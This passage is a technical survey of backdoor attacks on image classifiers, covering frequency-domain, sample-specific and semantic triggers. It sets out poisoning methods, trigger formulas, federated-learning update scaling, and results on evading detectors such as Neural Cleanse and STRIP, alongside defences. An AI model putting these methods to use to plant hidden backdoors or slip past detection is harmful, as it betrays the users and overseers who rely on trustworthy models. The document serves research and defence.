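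The attack success rate (ASR) depended heavily on the trigger's frequency. On CIFAR-10, it was 99.9% at (28, 28), 90.4% at (12, 12) and 13.7% at (8, 8). This fits Flynn and colleagues' finding that triggers work best where clean images vary least, since high-frequency coefficients are normally close to zero. However, the ASR did not always fall with frequency, as it was 70.9% at (4, 4).

FTrojan evaded several defences that look for patches. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored models scores of 1.62 and 1.85, below its threshold of 2, and STRIP missed 77% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 98% on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues also used three standard outlier detectors to rank images by how unusual their DCT coefficients were. Only 5% to 6% of the top-ranked images were poisoned, about what random picking would give at a 5% poisoning rate. But these detectors were not trained on examples of damaged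 images, so the test does not show that FTrojan would evade one that was, such as Zeng and colleagues' detector.

### Picking frequencies to suit the network or the filter

Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, considered FTrojan's choice of frequencies arbitrary. Their attacker controls training and trains a clean network, then adds one wave at a time to a batch of images and counts the network's errors. The attacker puts the trigger in the frequencies that cause the most errors.

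They used the Fourier transform, which also splits an image into waves but records a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase) for each one. With 𝓕 for the transform, the trigger is:

T(x) = 𝓕⁻¹(𝓕(x)(1 − M) + A)

The mask M is 1 at the chosen frequencies and 0 elsewhere, and A holds the attacker's values. This is the patch formula applied to frequencies. The trigger overwrites coefficients instead of adding to them, so the change in the pixels differs between images. If the attacker's value is 50, a coefficient of 10 rises by 40 and a coefficient of 70 falls by 20.

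On ImageNet with 1% of the training set poisoned, the most sensitive frequencies gave an ASR of 87.7%. Two random selections gave 54% and 57%, and two selections of the least sensitive frequencies gave 0.3% and 23%. The advantage was smaller at a 2% poisoning rate, where one of the least sensitive selections reached 92.8%. However, its PSNR was only about 31 dB, compared with about 47 dB for the best frequencies.

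Yue and colleagues' clean-label attack uses frequencies chosen to survive filtering. It filters the target class's images and keeps the 50 frequencies that change least. Of these, it picks those that vary most between images, so that overwriting them produces a different pixel pattern in each image. It then sets each chosen coefficient slightly above its average.

On CIFAR-10, this procedure selected (1, 10), (1, 9) and (0, 10). Yue and colleagues compared them with a trigger at (28, 0), (30, 0) and (31, 0):

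| Trigger | PSNR | ASR | ASR after a Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| High frequencies | 31.2 dB | 97.2% | 4.3% |
| Selected frequencies | 24.1 dB | 91.0% | 86.1% |

A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which removes fine detail. The selected trigger survived it but changed the image more. The filter also cut benign accuracy from 90.6% to 57.3%, so few defenders would use it at that strength.

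The same attack left a trace in the network's internal features. Activation Clustering flagged every clean image of the target class and missed 57% of the poisoned ones. If all the clean images were in the flagged group, the other group contained only poisoned images. The clustering had then isolated more than half of the poisoned images, but the defence discarded the wrong group. Yue and colleagues instead take the result as evidence of stealth.

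### Mixing amplitudes

*FIBA* borrows its trigger from a second photograph. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, relied on the fact that phase carries most of the information about where edges and objects are. The attack keeps the phase of the original image and blends only the amplitudes:

A′ = [(1 − α)Aₓ + αAₜ]M + Aₓ(1 − M)

Aₓ and Aₜ are the amplitudes of the original and the second photograph. The mask M selects the lowest frequencies, about 4% of the spectrum at the default setting. With α = 0.15, if the amplitude is 200 in the original and 400 in the second photograph, the blended amplitude is 0.85 × 200 + 0.15 × 400 = 230.

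With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.5% on photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. Benign accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 86.2% for a clean model. Pruning 80% of the neurons in a layer left the ASR above 90%.

After ordinary training, blending in the amplitudes of photographs other than the attacker's still activated the backdoor 83.1% of the time. Feng and colleagues reduced this to 7.2% by also training on correctly labelled images blended with 1,000 decoy photographs, an idea they took from WaNet's noise mode.

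FIBA is less convincing on CIFAR-10. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2024) reports an ASR of 68.8% at a 5% poisoning rate, with a PSNR of 29.7 dB. Hammoud and Ghanem measured 95.1% at the same rate, but with a PSNR of 19.4 dB. They used a different network, and the lower PSNR suggests that they also blended in much more of the second photograph.

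*A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) reports that both FIBA and FTrojan remain visible in the frequency domain. Qiao and colleagues' averaged spectra support this finding. FTrojan produces two bright spikes, at the centre and in the corner, and FIBA produces a visible colour shift.

### Searching the low frequencies

Qiao and colleagues wanted a trigger that would survive filters without leaving such marks. Their attack, LFBA, adds small amounts to three coefficients, as FTrojan does, but it searches only the lowest 18% or so of the spectrum. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's network and uses a partly trained substitute. The search repeats four steps:

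1. Pick frequencies and amounts at random, within a size limit.
2. Add this trigger to the poisoned images and briefly train the substitute on them.
3. Compute a score: the substitute's loss on the triggered images plus the size of the change to the spectrum.
4. Keep the new trigger if its score is better than the best so far.

The paper calls this simulated annealing, an optimisation method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum. As described, this version never does, so it is closer to a random search.

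On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training set poisoned, the ASR was 99.9% and the PSNR 44.3 dB. FTrojan's failure at (8, 8) therefore doesn't rule out low frequencies. An attacker who tests many combinations can find some that a network learns easily.

Qiao and colleagues then filtered the test images. For comparison, they ran the same search over the full spectrum:

| Filter | FTrojan ASR | Full-spectrum search ASR | LFBA ASR | LFBA model's benign accuracy |
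|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 92.9% |
| Gaussian, 3×3 | 6.5% | 7.8% | 98.5% | 72.2% |
| Wiener, 3×3 | 10.5% | 6.9% | 98.2% | 71.9% |

A Wiener filter smooths flat areas more than edges. The low-frequency trigger survived both filters, while the full-spectrum version failed, so its robustness comes from being restricted to low frequencies. JPEG compression also discards mostly fine detail, and LFBA survived it better than FTrojan.

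The evidence that LFBA is hard to detect in the spectrum is weaker. It consists of averaged spectra that look as smooth as those of clean images, but a trained detector can find differences that don't show in an average. Zeng and colleagues' results with smooth triggers suggest that retraining a detector on low-frequency examples would recover some of the lost detections. Whether this is useful would depend on the number of false alarms, because clean photographs vary most at low frequencies.

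### Filtering the spectrum

Filters work better against high-frequency triggers than attackers have suggested. Wang and colleagues conclude that filtering reduces accuracy too much, and a 3×3 Gaussian filter did reduce it by 17 percentage points on CIFAR-10. But BM3D, a denoising method that compares similar regions of an image, cut FTrojan's ASR to 15.8% and reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, a loss many users would accept. BM3D reduced accuracy by a similar amount against LFBA but left the ASR at 99.1%.

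Another defense is to pass each image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Hammoud and Ghanem found that this almost completely disabled their trigger. They also pointed out that an attacker can counter this defense by including reconstructed copies of the poisoned images in the training set.

They also suggested inspecting the finished model, because a backdoored network often becomes unusually sensitive to the frequencies that carry the trigger. When the attacker chose frequencies at random, a map of the network's sensitivity showed scattered spots at those positions. The effect was milder when the trigger used frequencies to which the clean network was already sensitive.

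Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, present a defence that does not require guessing which frequencies the attacker used. It shrinks the image, then enlarges it with a network that fills in plausible detail. If the classifier's answer does not change, the defence divides the Fourier spectrum into rings, from low to high frequency, and removes one ring at a time. A changed answer suggests that the removed ring held the trigger. When removing any of several rings changes the answer, the defence removes the one with the highest frequency, because this usually damages the image least.

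The ten attacks used to test Lite-BD included a low-frequency trigger. On CIFAR-10, three earlier defences left its ASR at 97%, 75% and 40%, while Lite-BD cut it from 99.7% to 1.6%. Images with this trigger took 0.12 seconds each, compared with 0.02 for those with a patch, so most of them probably needed the ring-by-ring stage. Benign accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.0% to 76.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, because removing a ring can also change the classifier's prediction for clean images. The tests did not include FTrojan, FIBA or LFBA.

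### Newer attacks and detectors

Recent attacks are designed to put triggers in parts of the spectrum that a general-purpose filter or detector is likely to miss. *WPDA* (2024) uses wavelet packets, which split an image into frequency bands while keeping track of where in the image each detail occurs. It analyses the dataset to infer which bands networks rely on, and puts the trigger there. *SFIBA* (2025) writes frequency triggers into small regions of the image, with a different trigger for each target class. The formula is T(x) = (1 − m)x + G(mx), where m selects the region and G makes the frequency change. *3S-Attack* (2025) aims to hide the trigger in the pixels, the spectrum and the network's internal features at once. *FreqDoor* (2026) extends frequency triggers to models that combine images and text.

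Detectors have also become less dependent on particular triggers. *3S-Attack* describes one defence that clusters images by their frequency content and works without information about the trigger's shape or the target label. Another defence trains a classifier on the spectral anomalies that triggers cause.

Some attacks still use high-frequency triggers, such as Yang and colleagues' checkerboard. These triggers are easy to learn but also easy to filter out, so they suit an attacker who can alter very few images and expects no filter. Low-frequency triggers work better against a defender who filters, though Miah and Bi's result is the best evidence so far that a defence can remove one without knowing its frequency in advance.

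## What changes when each image gets its own trigger?

Many early defences, including Neural Cleanse, SentiNet and STRIP, assume that one pattern works on every image. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that fixed triggers have another weakness, because a defender who obtains one triggered image can cut out the trigger, stamp it on correctly labelled images and retrain the model on them.

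In 2020 and 2021, researchers built several attacks whose triggers change from image to image and got past most defences of the time. The network still has to turn all the different triggers into the same answer, and some later defences look inside the network for what the triggers have in common.

### What counts as a sample-specific trigger

A widely used attack, which later papers call ISSBA or SSBA, comes with a formal definition by Li and colleagues. Write s(x) for the trigger that an attack puts into image x. The attack is sample-specific if:

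s(x) ≠ s(x′) for every two different images x and x′

The definition leaves open whether the trigger is what the attacker adds or the resulting change to the pixels. Li and colleagues say that blending doesn't meet it, because blending mixes the same picture p into every image. But blending changes the pixels of an image x by α(p − x), which differs between images, so they evidently take the trigger to be p.

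WaNet is harder to classify because it applies the same warp to every image but changes different pixels in each. If the trigger is the warp, it is fixed. If the trigger is the resulting pixel change, almost any two photographs get different triggers, but two plain-coloured images don't, because the warp leaves them unchanged. ISSBA raises the same problem because it uses the same network and hidden text for every image.

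Cheng and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that the difference between T(x) and x is not constant. Taken literally, it covers even an opaque white patch, because the patch changes a dark corner more than a light one.

It helps to separate three properties:

- The pattern varies if the pixel changes differ from image to image.
- The rule varies if the attacker does not apply the same fixed function to every image.
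- The trigger is exclusive if the pattern made for one image fails on another.

WaNet and ISSBA each use a fixed rule to generate a pattern that varies from image to image. Whether a trigger works only on its own image (exclusivity) depends on what the network has learned, so researchers have to measure it. Exclusivity matters most for the defenses Neural Cleanse and SentiNet, which try one candidate trigger on many images.

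### Random patterns in several places

The simplest attack by Salem and colleagues, Random Backdoor, varies the trigger independently of the image's content. The attacker fills a small square with random pixels, pastes it at one of four positions and gives the image the target label. The network learns to respond to any such square at those positions. The attacker needs access only to the training data. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than two percentage points.

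Their second attack, BaN, uses a small generator network that turns a list of random numbers into a patch. The attacker trains it together with the classifier:

1. Run clean images through the classifier and compute the clean loss from their correct labels.
2. Generate a new patch for each image and paste it at a random allowed position.
3. Run the stamped images through the classifier and compute the backdoor loss from the target label.
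4. Update the classifier to reduce the sum of the two losses, and the generator to reduce the backdoor loss.

These losses don't reward the generator for varying its patches. On MNIST, it produced nearly identical patches until the team added a layer that randomly switches off some of its outputs. A third version, c-BaN, also gives the generator the target label, so one model can have a backdoor for every class. The patch's pattern determines the target class in c-BaN, whereas its position does in the other two versions.

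Increasing the number of patch positions from 4 to 16 made no difference to c-BaN, but allowing the patch anywhere in the image significantly reduced both ASR and benign accuracy. Joint training on MNIST needed patches on about 30% of the data. An attacker without control of training could use a generator trained beforehand on another dataset, which still gave a 100% ASR with about 10% of the data poisoned.

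These patches do not depend on the image, so they are dynamic but not sample-specific. Neural Cleanse and ABS still classified all the models as clean. However, every class in those models had its own backdoor, and Neural Cleanse works by finding a class that stands out from the others. The test therefore doesn't show that random patterns alone would have been enough to evade detection.

Other defences had partial success. MNTD trains a detector on many clean and backdoored networks. Of 50 such detectors, 98% flagged the Random Backdoor and c-BaN models, and 74% flagged the BaN model. The share for c-BaN fell to 2% only after the team trained the attack against its own copy of the detector. STRIP failed for some target labels, but the team had first halved the patches' strength.

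When each image had its own trigger, Februus, which cuts out the most influential region of an image and paints over the gap, reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 72% and 82%. Against a fixed patch, it reduced the rate to 0.25%. Saliency maps still highlighted the random patches, because the patches were compact even though their pixels varied.

### A trigger that fails on other images

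In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) made exclusivity an explicit goal. Their attack uses the patch formula, T(x) = (1 − m)x + mp, but generator networks compute the mask m and the pattern p from the image x. The attacker controls training and trains the mask generator first, then the pattern generator g together with the classifier.

Left to itself, g would settle on a single pattern. The attack prevents this with a diversity loss, which it computes for pairs of images:

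L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

Suppose two images are 20 units apart. If their patterns are 10 units apart, the loss is 2, but if the patterns are only 0.1 units apart, it is 200. The generator can therefore reduce the loss by producing different patterns for different images.

During training, each image has a 10% chance of receiving its own trigger and the target label. It has another 10% chance of receiving a trigger made for a different image while keeping its correct label, which Nguyen and Tran call the cross-trigger mode. Otherwise it stays unchanged. The total loss is the classification loss plus the diversity loss.

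| Dataset | Benign accuracy | ASR | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| GTSRB | 99.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% |

On CIFAR-10, applying triggers to images they were not made for raised the error rate from 5.4% to 11.8%. Each trigger therefore works mostly on its own image, but it still causes some errors on others.

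Varying the pattern was not enough to hide the backdoor. When Nguyen and Tran removed the cross-trigger mode but kept the diversity loss, the trigger made for one image worked on others, and the model scored 9.43 on Neural Cleanse, far above the detection threshold of 2. When they removed only the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. The classifier then had to learn two labels for the same image with the same trigger, and its accuracy stayed at 10%.

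The cross-trigger mode keeps the network from relying on a simpler version of the trigger, which is also the purpose of the noise mode that Nguyen and Tran later used in WaNet.

The complete attack passed Neural Cleanse on all three datasets. STRIP failed to detect it because blending in a second picture breaks the match between the trigger and the image. Pruning never left benign accuracy much higher than the attack success rate, and saliency maps showed no compact region. The backdoor is hard to detect in the model, but the trigger patterns are visible and, as Nguyen and Tran acknowledge, unnatural.

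### Hiding the same text in every image

ISSBA is designed for an attacker who can alter only the training data. It adapts a method for hiding messages in pictures. An encoder network takes an image and a short text, such as the name of the target label, and returns a slightly altered image. A decoder network then tries to read the text back. The attacker trains both on clean images by minimising:

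L = 2.0 L_pixel + 1.5 L_LPIPS + 0.5 L_critic + 1.5 L_text

L_pixel measures pixel changes, and L_LPIPS measures perceptual distance. L_critic comes from another network and also penalises visible distortion. L_text measures errors in the recovered text. The encoder fits the message to each image, so the same text becomes different noise in different pictures. The attacker encodes the text into some training images and gives them the target label. The victim then trains as usual.

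Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images in each of two datasets, a 200-class subset of ImageNet and a set of face images of 100 celebrities. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.5% on ImageNet and 100% on the faces, and benign accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both. Poisoning 2% was enough for an ASR above 95%.

With so many classes, a 10% poisoning rate is very high. The ImageNet subset had 500 training images per class, and the attack relabelled 10,000 images as the target class. If they all came from other classes, poisoned images made up about 95% of the target class, and anyone who counted the images in each class would notice.

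This imbalance may also explain why Spectral Signatures gave clean images unexpectedly high scores. Li and colleagues count this as resistance to the defence, but the method gives high scores to images far from the class average, and in a class that is 95% poisoned, those are the clean images.

Li and colleagues call the trigger invisible, although its PSNR on ImageNet was only 27.2 dB. That corresponds to a typical change of about 11 steps per colour value, with the largest changes around 83 steps. They judged the images to look natural but did not test this with viewers.

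The ISSBA paper tested exclusivity by adding the noise made for one test image to another. The attack success rate fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but stayed at 98.1% on the face dataset. The paper attributes this to the face photographs being similar enough for one image's trigger to work on another. So on faces, an attacker could in practice reuse one pattern, even though ISSBA meets the formal definition of a sample-specific trigger.

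That result weakens their account of why the defences fail. Neural Cleanse had trouble with the face model too, even though one pattern would have worked on nearly every face. The more likely reason in that case is that the noise covers the whole image, while Neural Cleanse looks for a small trigger.

ISSBA also resisted STRIP and SentiNet. After Li and colleagues pruned 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, ISSBA's ASR was still above 95%, while the ASRs of stamped and blended patches had dropped sharply.

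### Training the noise with the classifier

ISSBA's encoder learns to hide text without any knowledge of the classifier. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, instead trained the generator to find whatever faint noise the classifier could learn most easily. The trigger is T(x) = x + g(x), and the two networks have different goals:

- The classifier minimises ½L(f(x), y) + ½L(f(T(x)), t), summed over the training images.
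- The generator minimises L(f(T(x)), t), with no pixel value changing by more than ε.

Here L is the classification loss. The experiments set ε to 0.005, or about 1.3 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

Doan and colleagues train the classifier against a fixed generator for one pass through the data, while also training a copy of the generator. The copy then replaces the original. Updating both networks at every step could stall training, because each would have to adapt to constant changes in the other. After 50 passes, they freeze the generator and continue training only the classifier. The attacker needs full control of training.

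The ASR rounded to 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Benign accuracy was equal to or slightly higher than that of the WaNet models. In a viewer test with the same design as WaNet's, 50.4% of the answers were wrong, about the rate expected from guessing.

LIRA stayed below the Neural Cleanse detection threshold on all four datasets, its STRIP results resembled those of clean models, and saliency maps barely changed when the trigger was present. The noise varied between images, but the losses do not require each image's noise to work only on that image, and the tests did not include swapping noise between images. A follow-up, *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021), extended the approach to the network's internal features in response to improving defences.

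### Making every picture look like a sunset

Cheng and colleagues' attack, DFST, changes the style of the whole picture. It uses CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate between two sets of images without matched pairs. One generator turns ordinary pictures into sunset scenes, and a second turns them back. Two other networks check whether the results look real, and a consistency penalty applies when a picture converted and then converted back differs from the original. The attacker keeps the sunset generator secret and uses it to insert the trigger.

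Ordinary poisoning planted the backdoor, but the sunset pictures were all slightly purple, and the classifier learned the colour instead of the style. ABS therefore detected the backdoor by reconstructing a simple purple filter.

The attack therefore includes a process that the paper calls detoxification, which the attacker repeats:

1. Poison the classifier until the ASR is high.
2. Find the neurons whose output rises sharply when the trigger is present.
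3. Train a small network to alter clean images so that they excite one of these neurons and receive the target label, while changing the other neurons and the picture as little as possible.
4. Add the altered images to the training data with their correct labels and retrain.

Step 3 recovers the shortcut the classifier has learned, and step 4 teaches the classifier to ignore it. The first rounds mostly produced colour filters, and later rounds produced subtler features. The process ends when the small network can no longer find a simple feature that works. It took 1 to 2.5 hours, plus about 5 hours to train CycleGAN.

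After the initial poisoning, the attack success rate was at least 97.8% on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet, and 85% to 92% on a face dataset. It stayed high during detoxification on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. After detoxification, neither ABS nor Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor.

The sunset style is not subtle, though. Classifiers without a backdoor recognised only 55% to 61% of the restyled CIFAR-10 images, compared with more than 91% of the originals. Cheng and colleagues consider this acceptable because those classifiers had never seen sunset pictures. In the same test, an Instagram filter reduced accuracy further, to between 30% and 35%.

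### What the triggers still have in common

All of these attacks vary the trigger's pixels from image to image but depend on something that stays the same. ISSBA reuses one encoder and one text, while the input-aware attack, LIRA and DFST each reuse a trained generator. Even Random Backdoor always generates its squares the same way and places them in the same few positions.

The network can learn to detect traces that the encoder leaves in every trigger instead of learning the individual patterns. Li and colleagues added ISSBA triggers to photographs from an unrelated dataset and to images of random noise, and the attack success rate was at least 99.9% in every case. The classifier had apparently learned to detect these traces in almost any picture.

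The structure of a typical classifier also gives a more general reason to expect a common trace. Its last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of internal features, so every successful trigger has to shift those features in favour of the target label. Abad and colleagues argue that the shifts should therefore have a large component along their average, the backdoor direction, even when the triggers look completely different.

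Suppose a network has two internal features and the target label's score is their sum. One image's trigger raises the first feature by 3, and another's raises the second by 3. The shifts point in different directions, but each adds 3 to the score and lies at 45 degrees to the average of the two.

However, the common part may be too small to separate poisoned images from clean ones. Spectral Signatures looks for this separation and found none in WaNet's poisoned images. *Lilith* (2026) concludes from the input-aware attack, ISSBA and similar work that a trigger need not look the same each time, but it leaves open which properties of the internal features allow triggers the network has never seen to produce the same answer.

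Some defences search directly for a trigger's effect on the model's internal features. *UNICORN* (2023) assumes that a trigger gives certain features a particular set of values, whatever the image, and looks for a transformation that does the same. GangSweep, an earlier method designed to handle triggers that take several forms, uses a generative network to reconstruct possible triggers. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), the patterns reconstructed from a backdoored model shift the features by large, similar amounts in different images.

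### How later defences have done

Defences that don't look for a shared pixel pattern have made the most progress. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed TeCo, a detector that needs only the labels the model returns. TeCo applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, to an incoming image, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level at which the label changes, or 6 if it never changes. It then computes the standard deviation of these numbers.

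With four kinds of damage, a clean image might change label at levels 3, 3, 4 and 3, a standard deviation of 0.4. A triggered image might change label at levels 1 and 2 for two kinds of damage and never change for the other two, which are each counted as 6. The standard deviation is then 2.3. Some kinds of damage destroy the trigger quickly while others barely affect it, and this difference can reveal a trigger that appears in only one image.

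Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on seven attacks, including the input-aware attack, ISSBA, LIRA and WaNet. They report an AUROC about 10% higher than that of earlier detectors. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random triggered image higher than a random clean one. They also tried to build attacks that avoid the unevenness and concluded that this would be hard with existing triggers. They suspect the unevenness arises because one network has to learn two tasks.

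Their comparison lists two other detectors that can handle sample-specific triggers, and both need clean data. One is Zeng and colleagues' frequency detector. The other is Beatrix, from *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), which also needs access to the model's internals. Beatrix uses Gram matrices, tables of how strongly pairs of internal features occur together.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues finds that many older tools for reconstructing triggers still struggle with input-aware and sample-specific attacks. DeBackdoor, a newer method, searches through many kinds of trigger without access to the model's internals, and *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports near-perfect detection in its tests. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) finds that DeBackdoor clearly identified the target label of a LIRA model with a high attack success rate (ASR),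 but the signal became much weaker when the attacker deliberately lowered the ASR.

Training methods that stop a backdoor from forming can also work when the pixel changes vary from image to image. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the proposed defence cut WaNet's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 92.3% to 1.3%, while benign accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.9%.

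Retraining a finished model can also suppress generated triggers. In tests by Abad and colleagues, BAN reduced the input-aware attack's ASR to 21.1% and NAD reduced it to 10.4%. Their alternative triggers still reached 74.2% after BAN and 85.0% after NAD. As with the patch backdoor, some of that success could be due to ordinary adversarial weakness.

The apparent loss of benign accuracy from such repairs is harder to judge. *TARE* (2026) examined the CIFAR-10 results of BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under the same conditions. Before any repair, the backdoored models' benign accuracies spanned 31 percentage points, partly because some attacks trained their models without gradually lowering the learning rate. Fine-tuning or NAD brought them all to within 3.5 points of each other.

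A repair can therefore appear harmless, or even appear to improve a model, because the attack's training left the model performing poorly. ISSBA's model was one of five that performed well before repair, so its figures are less prone to this problem. For a model that performed poorly before repair, a fairer test would compare the repaired model with an unpoisoned one given the same training and the same repair.

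## Can an ordinary visual feature serve as the trigger?

A backdoor can respond to something as ordinary as a pair of sunglasses or the colour of a car. Such a feature already looks different in every picture, so the attacker doesn't need a generator network to vary it and sometimes doesn't need to edit any images. But a suitable feature is hard to find, because it must appear in enough pictures to train on without being so common that it activates the backdoor in pictures the attacker had nothing to do with.

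### Semantic, physical or spurious?

A semantic trigger is a meaningful visual feature rather than an artificial pattern. Abbasi and colleagues give natural attributes and accessories, such as glasses, as examples. The term "physical" refers instead to how a trigger gets into the image, and means that it was in front of the camera when someone took the photograph.

A trigger can be both semantic and physical, such as sunglasses that a person wears for the photograph or a car with real green paint. If someone adds the sunglasses or the green colour later with an image editor, the trigger is only semantic. A printed checkerboard taped to a person's forehead is only physical.

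A classifier can also learn a misleading link, called a spurious correlation, without any attacker. If most of the people in sunglasses in a set of face photographs happen to have black hair, a hair-colour classifier trained on that set may label anyone in sunglasses as black-haired. An attacker could produce the same behaviour by relabelling faces with sunglasses as black-haired, so it may not be possible to tell from the finished model whether an attack took place.

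Training labels usually distinguish a backdoor from an accidental correlation, because a dirty-label attack uses false labels and an accidental correlation arises from correct ones. But if a clean-label attacker supplies only photographs of black-haired people in sunglasses, every label is correct, and only intent separates the attack from an accident. A classifier that labels green cars as birds is more suspicious, because it is unlikely to learn that from correctly labelled photographs.

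Untampered models also respond to small features of other classes. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe one such ImageNet model in *EX-RAY*, which distinguishes hummingbirds from juncos, another kind of bird. A 25×25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak made the model misclassify 78% of hummingbird photographs. They call the patch a natural trigger and consider such triggers inevitable wherever two classes differ by only a few features.

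### Relabelling photographs that already exist

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) planted semantic backdoors using unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures of cars. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their private data, and a server averages their changes into the shared model. The attacker controls one or a few participants and wants the shared model to classify cars with a certain feature as birds.

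They tried three features, all of them rare in CIFAR-10:

- green paint (30 images)
- racing stripes (21 images)
- a wall with vertical stripes behind the car (12 images)

For each feature, they held back three images for testing and labelled the rest "bird". The attacker's participant trained on batches of 64 images, 20 of which showed the feature, with a little random noise added to help the model generalise.

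Averaging would normally dilute one participant's changes. There were 100 participants, and the server divided each change by 100, so the attacker multiplied its change by 100 before submitting it. For example, if a weight in the shared model is 0.50 and the attacker wants it to be 0.52, the attacker submits 0.50 + 100 × 0.02 = 2.50. The server then adds a hundredth of the 2.00 difference to 0.50, which gives 0.52. This scaling works best late in training, when the honest participants' changes mostly cancel out.

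After a single round with one malicious participant, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time, and accuracy on the main task did not change. The backdoor then faded as honest participants continued training. Ordinary data poisoning by one participant in one round failed.

An ordinary visual feature can activate a backdoor without anyone editing the image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Once the model has the backdoor, every car that uses the model and passes the advertisement may make the mistake without further action by the attacker.

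The team measured the near-perfect success rate on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three held-out images. *PRECAD* (2021) used the same striped-wall trigger and found 12 suitable images in the CIFAR-10 training set and four in the test set, so it also had to test on rotated and cropped copies.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also gave only the attacker training images with the feature. They report that the attack still works if honest participants have similar images, but the backdoor doesn't last as long. The striped wall worked better than green paint, and they suspect this is because green paint was closer to what the honest participants' images contained.

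### Searching public datasets for triggers

An attacker who wants more than a dozen images can look for objects that often appear alongside others. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, automated this search for ImageNet and Open Images, a collection in which people have checked the labels for the objects in each picture. The search has four steps:

1. Draw a graph with one point for each kind of object. Connect two points if the objects appear together in enough pictures, and record the number of pictures on the line.
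2. Look for well-connected points, such as jeans, which appear with guitars, motorcycles, skateboards and horses. These are the candidate triggers.
3. For each candidate, choose classes that often appear with it but rarely with each other. Otherwise, the classifier might link the target label to a skateboard instead of the jeans.
4. Keep pictures without the trigger as clean images, and give pictures with the trigger the target label.

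Wenger and colleagues required at least five classes per trigger, each with 200 clean images and 50 images that also showed the trigger. They list 25 different objects that met these conditions in ImageNet, including doormats, plastic bags and wigs, and nine in Open Images, including wheels, chairs and sunglasses. They excluded human features such as eyes and hands because these could easily appear in a picture by chance and activate the backdoor.

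They then trained ten-class models with a 20% poisoning rate, using three triggers from each dataset:

| Dataset | Benign accuracy without a backdoor | Benign accuracy with a backdoor | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images | 79% | 72% | 68% |
| ImageNet | 81% | 70% | 58% |

These backdoors are much weaker than most in the earlier sections, and they reduce benign accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points. Real photographs are messier than stamped ones, since jeans may be partly hidden or at the edge of the picture, and a picture with several objects has no single obvious label. The ImageNet object labels were also unreliable, because they came from another model. In a check of 20 images, they included 14 objects that weren't there and missed 16 that were.

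Choosing classes that rarely appear together improved both benign accuracy and the attack success rate on Open Images, where skipping that step lowered them to 58% and 63%. On ImageNet, skipping it lowered benign accuracy to 59% but raised the attack success rate to 71%.

### The cost of a common feature

For a semantic trigger, the ASR on unedited photographs is also the rate of accidental activation. The 68% on Open Images means that the classifier mislabeled about two thirds of the unedited pictures containing the trigger object. An attacker might count this as success, but a user unaware of the attack would see the classifier fail on pictures of jeans.

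The overall damage depends on how many ordinary images contain the feature. If that share is q, and the model would otherwise classify those images correctly, accuracy falls by about q × ASR. Take a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 (50,000 training and 10,000 test images) and an ASR of 70%:

| Share of images with the feature | Training images available | Extra errors in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 350 |
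| 0.5% | 250 | 35 |
| 0.05% | 25 | 3 or 4 |

If the feature appears in 5% of images, the attacker has plenty of training material, but accuracy drops by 3.5 percentage points and the errors all involve the same object. The user is unlikely to notice anything if the feature appears in 0.05% of images, but then the attacker has only 25 photographs for training.

Common features are also less reliable triggers because they appear in many clean training images. If 1,000 training images show jeans and the attacker can relabel only 200, the other 800 train the model to ignore the jeans. A classifier that matched these proportions would give the target label a probability of about 20% when it detected jeans, which is too low for a reliable backdoor. A stamped patch avoids this problem because almost every training image that contains it is poisoned.

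The usual tests can miss accidental activation because they measure benign accuracy only on images without the trigger. Wenger and colleagues measured it this way, so the 72% and 70% in their results exclude errors on jeans or doormats. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) used cars in front of striped walls as the trigger and removed such pictures from the honest participants' data and the ordinary test set to keep the trigger unique.

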